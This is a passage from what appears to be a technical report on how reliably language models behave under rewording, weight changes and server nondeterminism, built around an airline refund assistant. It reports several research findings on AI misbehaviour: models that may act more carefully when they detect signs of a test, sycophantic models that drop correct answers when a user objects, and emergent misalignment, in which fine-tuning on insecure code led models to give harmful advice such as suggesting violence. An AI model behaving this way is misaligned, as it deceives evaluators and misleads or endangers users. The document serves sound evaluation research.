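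Later work has weakened that conclusion. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models, all with public weights, and analysed the results with a statistical model that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change between the original and altered problems. The 5,000 altered problems come from 100 templates, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

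Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh's group had tried to keep the ranges similar, so some models may simply have made more arithmetic mistakes. The measured effect of new numbers also depended on the prompt format. For five of the eight models with a significant change, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

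The 2024 finding that irrelevant clauses lower accuracy has held up less well. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with newly written clauses, because the original set was never public. With all 945 usable clauses, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. Another model, GPT-5.5, then removed every clause that a reasonable reader might take into account, such as a remark that officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers. On the remaining 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

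A model did that filtering, and it may have tended to remove the clauses that confuse models. A second model, given the same job, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, although the drops in accuracy were still not significant. With 117 problems and accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about two points, so the test could have missed a real drop of three or four points. Even so, the kiwi problem now looks like weak evidence about reasoning. People seldom mention that some of the fruit is small unless it matters, so a model that subtracts the small ones may be making a sensible guess about what the question means.

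### Measurements on newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent systems, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both of which now have successors. The researchers, most of them at Meta, made four kinds of change to established benchmarks: word-level changes, such as typing errors and stray spaces; extra characters around the prompt, such as quotation marks or blank lines; added context, such as personas and emotional phrases; and paraphrase. In checks by a language model and by human experts, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them.

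The table shows how many percentage points the most harmful version of each kind of change took off the score, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

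Padding had little effect on the stronger models, but it lowered the smallest Llama's score by more than 20 points. The stronger models' advantage was much smaller with typing errors, which an airline should expect from passengers writing on their phones. GPT-5 might do better with its normal amount of reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.5 still lost an average of 2.4 points from three word-level changes when it reasoned step by step, compared with 2.8 when it didn't.

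The low figures for paraphrase deserve some caution. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases that Romanou's group used, and the group notes that a language model may tidy up a question and make it easier to answer. A model also wrote Faghih's paraphrases. Passengers' rewordings are likely to be messier than either set.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the results into a part between items and a part within items, as in the earlier comparison of systems A and B, but here the variation within an item comes from different wordings. Their brittleness score is the within-item share of the total variance. It was about half for most models with public weights and over a quarter for the commercial ones. If a system is right 90% of the time and its brittleness score is 25%, about 4.5% of its results will differ between two wordings chosen at random. The reported scores are upper limits, because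 the researchers ran each version once and some results would have changed even with the same wording. The score can also mislead when accuracy is very high, because a system with only a few errors, all dependent on wording, would score near 100%.

Rewording has little effect on some models in some tasks. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports tests of which of two things a model would attend to first, such as a watercolour or a healthy dog in a raincoat when rain starts to fall on both. The tests used only paraphrases that neither of two judges objected to. Across 262 questions, none of the four models tested showed a reliable shift in how often it put the living subject first. This is good evidence that the overall tendency was stable, but weaker evidence that individual answers were, because opposite changes cancel out in the rates compared.

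*PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. The rate at which paraphrasing a question flipped the answer varied elevenfold between models on the same benchmark. Answers flipped most often when the paraphrase switched between asking about the presence and the absence of a finding without changing the meaning, and least often when it replaced single words with synonyms.

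A model can be fairly accurate and still extremely sensitive to wording. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a medical image model with 78.7% accuracy changed 74% of its predictions when testers reworded the questions. Further training aimed at the problem cut the rate to 13%, so developers who measure this sensitivity may be able to reduce it.

Rewording a question makes small changes to the scores that a model gives to the possible next tokens, which can reverse the answer if "yes" and "no" are almost level. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. In the same work, an answer that flipped had higher entropy than one that didn't about 82% of the time, measured from a single run. When the testers set aside the least certain fifth of the answers, the flip rate fell from 12.1% to 5.7% and the error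 rate from 8.6% to 3.3%. An airline could use entropy to decide which refund requests to send to a clerk, provided its supplier gives access to the probabilities.

### Sensitivity that comes from the marking

Rewording a question can change a model's score even when its answer stays the same. If the correct answer is "B" and the model replies "the second option", a program that checks only for the letter will mark the reply wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring errors like this.

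The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. They first scored the results with older methods, which either searched the reply for a fixed pattern or, for multiple-choice questions, ignored the reply and checked which option the model gave the highest probability. They then scored the results again by asking a second language model whether each reply matched the correct answer.

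Under the older marking, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model did the marking, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four models with public weights also changed much less between templates. The average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

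This is a serious objection to the older figures. Sclar's main results, including the 76-point spread, rely on comparing the probabilities of the answer options, one of the methods Hua's group criticises. Brittlebench requires a bare option letter, so some of its losses may come from replies in the wrong format. A language model used as a grader can make mistakes too, but Hua and colleagues compared their model's grades with those of human graders and found close agreement.

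Some sensitivity remains in the human grading, which covered answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Hua's group presents the other 73% of questions overall as a sign of stability. That is fair for average scores, because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. But a passenger makes only one request, so an opposite change in someone else's result doesn't help them.

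The objection is also weaker when software reads the answer. Suppose the airline's payment system acts only on replies that begin with "REFUND" or "VOUCHER". An assistant that writes "I'm happy to return your money" has understood the request, but the passenger doesn't get the refund. Marking that reply as a failure would be a mistake in a test of what the model knows, but correct in a test of whether the airline can rely on the whole system.

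### Changes that should change the answer

Low sensitivity is easy to achieve. An assistant that gives every passenger a voucher has a flip rate of zero, so it would get the top score on any test that rewards only stability.

The remedy is a paired test. The tester writes two versions of a request that are as alike as possible except for one detail that changes the correct answer. For the refund assistant, the passenger could cancel after 20 hours in one version and after 30 in the other. The system passes the pair only if it gets both right:

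pair score = (number of pairs with both versions right) / (number of pairs)

The table applies this to four imaginary assistants. Half of the requests qualify for a refund, and the reworded requests say "money back" instead of "refund".

| Assistant | Accuracy | Prompt-robustness ratio | Flip rate after rewording | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a voucher | 50% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Pays if the message says "refund" | 50% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
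| Chooses at random | 50% | about 1 | about 50% | about 25% |
| Follows the fare rule | 100% | 1 | 0% | 100% |

The prompt-robustness ratio can't distinguish between these assistants. The flip rate reveals which one depends on the word "refund", but it is perfect for both the assistant that always issues vouchers and the one that follows the rule. Only a low flip rate together with a high pair score shows that an assistant ignores the wording and responds to the facts.

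The altered arithmetic problems come close to a paired test, because new numbers normally change the answer, and a model that had memorised the old answer would get the new problem wrong. But Mirzadeh's group reported average scores for sets of problems, not the share of templates that a model got right in both the original and an altered form. For medical models, suitable questions already exist. *PSF-Med* excluded questions whose meaning had reversed, such as "Is X absent?" in place of "Is there X?", because they were not paraphrases. A paired test needs such questions, because the correct answer changes from yes to no.

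It is difficult to be sure that an edit does what the tester thinks it does. People argued, for example, over whether the size of the small kiwis was relevant. The airline can check its edits more easily because its fare rules specify exactly which details count.

When a user objects to an answer in conversation, a good system should change the answer if it is wrong and keep it if it is right. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with 11 frontier models about 760,000 times, comparing each reply to an objection with a control in which they had deleted the objection. They point out that the flip rate, which measures how often a model changes its answer, counts both corrections and cases where the model just gives in. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing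 out any reasoning.

The form of the objection also mattered. Huang and Zhang ranked the models by how often each changed its answer when the user asserted the opposite, then ranked them again for objections that expressed doubt without offering an alternative. The two rankings were almost unrelated, so a single sensitivity score for a model would depend heavily on which objections the tester used.

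### Signs of being tested

Test questions often contain signs that they are tests. The airline's 200 requests might all have booking references such as TEST001, come from passengers called John Smith and contain no spelling mistakes. These signs can affect a system's behaviour like any other detail of the input. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a system is more careful when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it handles requests from real passengers.

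Ordinary paraphrasing won't reveal whether an assistant answers differently when it sees signs of a test. If all five versions of a request contain the reference TEST001, the assistant may give the same careful answer to each and appear stable. The tester has to vary the signs of a test while keeping the task fixed. One way is to run old messages from real passengers twice, once unchanged and once with an opening line that says the conversation is a test. The flip rate between the two conditions shows whether the line affects the results. The direction of the flips matters more here than with paraphrases. If nearly all of them go from wrong to right when the line is present, the benchmark score overstates how well the assistant performs in normal use.

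The comparison should also cover the steps the assistant takes to reach its answer, such as checking the booking before it issues a refund. A system could give the same refund in both conditions but skip that check only when nothing suggests it is being tested.

Two results in the arithmetic studies hint that models respond to features typical of tests. Most models did better on the published GSM8K problems than on altered versions, as one would expect if they had seen the published ones in training. And a model that subtracts five small kiwis may be following a convention of school exams, where the numbers in a question are usually there to be used. Neither result shows that a model recognised a test and changed its behaviour because of it. Familiar problems can be easier even when a model doesn't recognise a test, and people also expect the details they hear in everyday conversation to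 be relevant. Separating these explanations requires a comparison that adds or removes the signs of a test while keeping the task the same.

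## How much does behaviour change when the model's weights change slightly?

Rewording a request doesn't change a model's weights, but people also modify the weights while a model is in use, usually to make it cheaper or better at a particular job.

Developers change a model's weights in four main ways. *Quantisation* stores each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit number has 16, so going from 16 bits to 4 moves every weight to one of the remaining values and shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. *Pruning* sets the weights that seem to matter least to zero, or removes whole layers. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new examples, such as an airline's past conversations about refunds. *Retraining* starts again from another random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples.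 The new weights may be far from the old ones, but the training procedure has barely changed, and developers tend to treat the resulting models as interchangeable.

### Sensitivity to a step in the weights

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a small change of weights as a step:

new weights = θ + εh

Here θ is the list of all the weights, ε is the length of the step, and h is its direction, a list of the same size giving the proportions in which the weights move. A model's *parameter sensitivity* in direction h is the change in its output distribution divided by ε, for small ε. One way to measure the change is *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a step takes the refund assistant from a 70% chance of a refund and 30% of a voucher to 60% and 40%, the total variation is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2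 = 0.1.

With only two outcomes, the effect of the direction is easy to calculate. Let P be the probability of a refund and g its gradient, which lists how fast P changes as each weight changes. For a model with q weights,

change in P ≈ ε (g · h)

worst-case sensitivity = |g|

typical sensitivity in a random direction = |g| / √q

where "typical" means the root mean square over all directions. For a model with 7 billion weights, √q is about 84,000. A tiny step in the worst direction therefore changes the chance of a refund about 84,000 times as much as a typical random step of the same length. The ratio applies to one request, and no single direction is the worst for every request. Still, a change that someone selects for its effect on the output can be far smaller than a random one and do just as much. Rounding errors are roughly random in this respect, whereas training selects a direction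 precisely because it changes the output.

Sensitivity also depends on the request and the temperature. Suppose the score for "refund" exceeds the score for "voucher" by d. The model then chooses "refund" with probability P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where T is the temperature, and P changes by P(1 − P)/T for each unit of change in d. If the scores are tied, that rate is 0.25 at a temperature of 1 and 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1, and it grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If the scores differ by 1, the rate falls from about 0.20 at a temperature of 1 to 0.0005 at 0.1. Chauvin's group proves a general version of this result and uses nearly tied inputs to detect changes in models behind online services. A slightly altered model will therefore treat most of the airline's passengers as before, but may reverse its decision for the few whose requests were already close calls.

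### Why distance between weights misleads

It would be convenient to report one distance between the old and new weights and say how much behaviour changed per unit. The trouble is that very different weights can compute the same function. Many neural networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A minimal example has one weight a before the ReLU and one weight b after it:

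f(x) = b · max(0, ax)

For any positive number c,

(b/c) · max(0, cax) = b · max(0, ax) = f(x)

because c comes out of the maximum and cancels. If a and b are both 1 and c is 1,000, the weights move from (1, 1) to (1000, 0.001). That is a distance of about 999, and no output has changed.

Subtracting 0.001 from b in each version lowers the original network's output by 0.1% but makes the rescaled network's output zero for every input, even though the two networks computed the same function before the change. A developer can also rescale whole layers without changing what the network computes, and can do something similar in language models that don't use ReLU. In a standard attention layer, for instance, a developer can multiply the matrix that produces the values by c and divide the matrix that follows it by c.

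A named intervention, such as "4-bit rounding by this method" or "one pass through these 5,000 examples at this learning rate", is easier to interpret. Another tester can repeat it, and it is the change the developer is deciding whether to make. Rounding methods that set their step size from the largest weight in each block also avoid the problem above, because multiplying a whole layer by c multiplies the step size by c too.

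### Rounding and pruning

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that compressing a model can change its answers while barely changing its benchmark accuracy, the main measure developers had used to judge compressed models. The paper compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with versions compressed by six quantisation schemes. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by 0 to 2%, but as many as 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Only one scheme, which kept the weights at 8 bits and the rest of the calculation at 16, caused almost no such switches. Counting switches from one wrong option to another would have raised the figures by a further 20 to 40%.

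Rounding the weights corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta's group attributes this to the gap in probability between a model's top two options. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so rounding changed wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit rounding scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

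Suppose such a model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000, and 30 of them become wrong. About 53 of its wrong answers also change, and if a third of those become right, it gains 18. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points, while 4.8% of the answers flip between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that usually more than a third of the changed wrong answers became right, which brings the gains and losses closer together.

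Flips were rarer on easy questions and in larger models. They were much more common on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where two of the schemes changed 12 to 30% of results. In a long calculation, a changed token has more chances to affect the answer. Pruning produced the same pattern as rounding. As the researchers removed more weights or layers, flips rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

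These models are old, but later work has found the same thing. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study by Rababah and colleagues, who rounded models to between 8 and 2 bits and found that behaviour diverged at moderate levels of rounding even where accuracy looked intact. In the largest follow-up, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), Almeida Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. She gave each copy the same text as its original and checked at every position whether the most probable next token had changed. The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies.

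Some of the copies had only random noise added to their weights, and comparing these with the compressed copies showed that rounding errors behave nearly like random steps. For the same overall divergence from the original, the compression methods shifted the gap between the top two tokens by 91.5% to 100.5% as much as noise did. Almeida Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns against assuming that the result applies to it.

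Compression reports usually give another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probabilities. When she compared copies across different models and texts, the copy with the lower Kullback–Leibler divergence had changed more tokens in 11% of pairs. The same mismatch occurred with total variation in only 1% of pairs. Total variation is therefore the better guide for an airline choosing between two compressed models from separate reports, though counting the flips on its own requests would be better still.

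A count of flips doesn't show whether they did any harm. Almeida Felicio compared two ways of pruning one small model, Gemma-3-4B, that produced the same divergence and nearly the same flip rate on GSM8K. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. Changes in single tokens also don't show how errors build up when a model writes a whole answer or an agent works through twenty steps. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) extends the comparison of compressed models from multiple-choice questions to coding and tool calling, which are closer to what the refund assistant does.

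Some answers would have flipped even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes how Blagojevich and Sunderland subtract this noise floor by reporting only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the software, changing the program that runs the model or changing how many requests it processes together. If 3% of the airline's results differ after a restart and 5% differ after rounding, the developer can attribute only about 2 percentage points to the rounding.

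Flips can be useful as warnings about individual answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* uses disagreement between two versions of a model in this way, and reports that they tend to disagree where entropy is high. In the medical-image tests, the answers that paraphrasing overturned also had high entropy. An airline without access to its model's probabilities could run a 16-bit and a 4-bit copy and send the requests on which they disagree to a clerk, although it would have to pay for both copies and would miss the errors they share.

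### Training again from another seed

Compression starts from a model whose behaviour the developer has already tested, but retraining does not, and a good test score is weak evidence that the new model will behave like the old one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Suppose every passenger in the airline's training data who cancelled within 24 hours wrote "I've just booked", and no other passenger did. One model might learn the time limit and another the phrase. Both would score perfectly on similar messages, but they would respond differently to a passenger who cancelled within 24 hours without writing the phrase.

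D'Amour's group trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs unlike the training data.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
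|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The drop in accuracy is a familiar weakness that all 50 copies shared. The new finding, shown in the last column, is that the copies differed more than 20 times as much on heavily pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs also gave little indication of how it would do on pixelated ones, so a developer who picked the copy with the highest ordinary score would have been choosing almost at random for pixelated images.

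The group found the same problem in models built for practical use. They compared ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, trained with different seeds in the last stage. The versions' results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on images from familiar cameras. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras but not for the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In language models of the time, the seed affected how much a model relied on gender stereotypes.

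Even the usual score varies between runs, and a few runs can give the wrong idea of its distribution. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, on image classification and on forecasting quantities such as road traffic. The forecasting models averaged 2.8 unusually bad runs per hundred, compared with 1.0 for the image classifiers. At the forecasting models' rate, a researcher who trains five models has only about a 13% chance of seeing an unusually bad run.

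Models with better average performance were not always more consistent. Among the image classifiers, Coakley and Gundersen found no significant relationship between a model's average accuracy and how much its results varied between seeds. More accurate forecasting models tended to vary less, but the relationship was only moderate. Longer training reduced the variation in some cases and increased it in others. For one small image classifier, the gap between the best and worst seeds shrank from 11 points to 1.2 as training went from 10 passes through the data to 200. For the forecasting model Autoformer, the gap tripled over ten passes, and its average error also grew.

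None of these models had more than about 86 million weights, and none was a language model, so the rates don't transfer to the refund assistant. Few people could afford to train a frontier model a hundred times to measure its rates. Fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat, though, and the seed also matters when fine-tuning large language models.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. They called this *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas.

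How often it happened depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, since selection can't have inflated it. Even 6% is a large change for a model whose new training data contained nothing about these subjects.

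The controls make it less likely that the result is just ordinary damage from fine-tuning. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on similar insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) says, more cautiously, that the educational framing removed most of the effect. Either way, flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. The code's implied purpose also seems to matter, although researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

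Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models from four families. They trained each one on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds. Each version completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. For the five models with a statistically significant difference on at least one seed, the table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored.

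| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The paper concludes that only 2 of the 12 models showed the effect consistently. This suggests that the effect is not universal, but the count is sensitive to the cut-off. The base version of DeepSeek had a larger difference on its weaker seed than Qwen3-235B had, and was not counted only because that difference was not statistically significant. All five models also moved in the same direction on both seeds. The safest reading is that the effect varies a great deal between models, tends to be stronger in the largest ones, and may not show up in a single training run.

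The effect also varies with the training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a more sceptical study, also produced misalignment through narrow training but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A difference in response length accounted for most of the apparent rapid recovery after a few good examples. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. These results undermine simple explanations of the effect, but they are less reassuring to developers, who can't know in advance which minor properties matter.

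Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training earlier often helped. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that showed the effect, they could stop when the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task but showed no significant misalignment. The lack of a significant difference does not prove safety, though, and under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three other remedies, which lowered the rate of misalignment but did not prevent it in particular contexts, some of them entirely harmless.

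A single rate can hide which behaviour has changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no effect. Models with similar overall rates had quite different behaviour profiles. However, they used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences between profiles may come from the seed rather than the data.

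The closest parallel for the airline would be fine-tuning on conversations in which clerks talked passengers out of refunds they were owed. Nobody has shown that this would cause emergent misalignment, but if it did, an airline that tested only refund requests afterwards would miss it, because the harm would appear in conversations about other subjects.

### What to measure again

The right test depends on how the weights changed, because the changes tend to cause different failures.

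| Change | What to compare it with | What to re-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding or pruning | The original model, run twice to find the noise floor | Losses and gains on each request, and complete tasks with tool calls |
| Retraining from a new seed | The old model and several other seeds | Stress tests on unusual requests, and the worst seed as well as the average |
| Fine-tuning | The model before training, and a control trained on the same prompts with good answers | The intended task, plus unrelated subjects, refusals and specific harmful behaviours |

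After rounding or pruning, a developer can reuse the old test requests, since the main risk is that the model's choice has changed where two options were nearly tied. They should list the requests whose answers went from right to wrong separately from those whose answers went from wrong to right. Fine-tuning needs the broadest check. If the budget allows, the developer should fine-tune with at least two seeds and test several saved versions from each run, since an effect may appear only later in training or with only some seeds.

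To decide whether to release a particular model, the developer has to test that model, regardless of how models trained with other random seeds performed. Testing those other models shows whether the training procedure reliably produces acceptable ones, which matters if the airline plans to retrain every few months.

Developers often combine changes to a model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it at 16 bits and then rounding the weights to 4 bits so that it costs less to run. A test between the two steps covers a model that won't be deployed, so the final tests should be on the rounded version. Keeping the 16-bit results lets developers tell which step caused any new failure.

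## Does the same model give the same answer from the same state?

On most servers, the airline's refund assistant won't always give the same reply to the same message, even if the weights haven't changed and the temperature is zero. The replies should be identical, because greedy decoding at that setting involves no random draws. The scores in the study of 60,000 programming attempts also varied from run to run at a temperature of zero, and computer arithmetic is one likely reason.

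### From a rounded sum to a different reply

Computers store most fractions inexactly. A *floating-point* number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and the computer rounds the result of each operation to fit. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

Rounding loses both small numbers if they are added to the large number one at a time, but not if they are added to each other first, because their sum is large enough to change the result.

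In the binary formats that language models use, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is 1.0078 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds 0.0016 to 1 first. In FP32, a 32-bit format with steps about 65,000 times finer, both orders give the same result.

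A model computes many long sums for every token, and the order of addition depends on how the software divides the work. The work runs on a GPU, a chip with many processor cores that calculate at the same time. A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch* to keep the cores busy.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how batch size can change the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the batch holds one request, the software splits the sum between two cores so that neither sits idle. One core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the GPU then adds the two results. When the batch holds four requests, each core handles whole requests and adds a, b, c and d in order. If the numbers are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and each addition is rounded to three significant digits, splitting the sum gives 101 and adding in order gives 100.

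The batch size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. A request sent at noon might share a batch with 30 others, while one sent at three in the morning might be processed alone. Many of the fastest GPU routines lack *batch invariance*, meaning that a request's numerical result can depend on how many other requests the server processes with it.

The differences are tiny, and they usually change nothing because one token's score is well ahead of the rest. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which the model was about to write either "know" or "have". In one run "know" had the higher probability, by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" did, by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two replies diverged at that word. By the formula for token probabilities, the lead in the first run corresponds to a score difference of 0.125, which is also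 the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, the two words were one rounding step apart in that run.

Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (*LLM-42*, 2026) sent 350 chat requests to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, first one at a time and then at six per second. The two replies to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

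The text of a response can change without changing the decision. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models GSM8K's 1,319 arithmetic test problems at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding throughout. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing only the load changed the text of 790 solutions but the final answer to 33 problems, or 2.5%. For Llama-3.1-70B, it changed 484 texts and 16 answers. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so these changes didn't show up in the average, as was also true of rewording and rounded weights.

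### Server load or racing threads?

Engineers often explain the variation differently. A GPU runs many threads, or strands of work, at once. In their explanation, the threads finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds the results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling. If this explanation were right, the same calculation could give a different result each time, even on a machine with no other users.

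In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a rival explanation, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company agrees that rounding makes the order of addition matter and that some GPU routines add results as they arrive, but points out that a language model doesn't normally use those routines when it generates text. The order is fixed for a given batch size, but the batch size varies, and the order changes with it.

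The company's engineers tested this by multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. The results were identical to the last bit, which would be very unlikely if they depended on which thread finished first. The engineers then multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first on its own and then as one of 2,048 rows. The row's results changed, even though the numbers in the row and the matrix were the same.

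These tests cover only one of the several operations a model uses. The stronger evidence is that the variation in a complete model disappeared when the engineers installed batch-invariant routines, even though the GPU's threads still ran in parallel.

The experiments by Yuan's group can't settle the question, because they compared different batch sizes, GPU types and numbers of GPUs, and each of these can change the order of addition whichever explanation is right. The measurements therefore remain useful even if the explanation about threads is wrong.

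The airline could make the reply to a disputed request repeatable by running it on an otherwise idle machine if the batch is the cause, but not if racing threads are. The software and hardware would have to stay the same. Running every request alone would also work, but Gond and colleagues warn that it severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle.

The other requests in a batch can affect the output, so strictly speaking they are part of the state. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would return the same replies, and in that sense it already has same-state reproducibility. But the airline can't see the other requests on a shared server or restore them for a test, so it needs a system whose replies don't depend on them.

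### One question asked a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

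With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 replies were identical. The engineers had to keep the order of addition constant in three operations: normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the model; matrix multiplication; and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. Attention was the hardest because the text keeps growing as the model writes. Standard software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, then use a different number of parts when the load changes. The new routine always uses blocks of 256, which gives three full blocks and one of 232, so each token falls in the same block however busy the server is.

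This made the server slower. The engineers measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using one GPU to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. Standard software took 26 seconds. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after they improved the attention routine, still about 60% longer than the standard time. They had made little effort to optimise the deterministic version.

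The 80 replies come from a single open-ended question with a long answer, so they don't show how often ordinary requests are affected. A refund assistant that writes several pages of reasoning before it decides has many more chances to encounter a near tie than one that states its decision in the first sentence.

### How number formats affect repeatability

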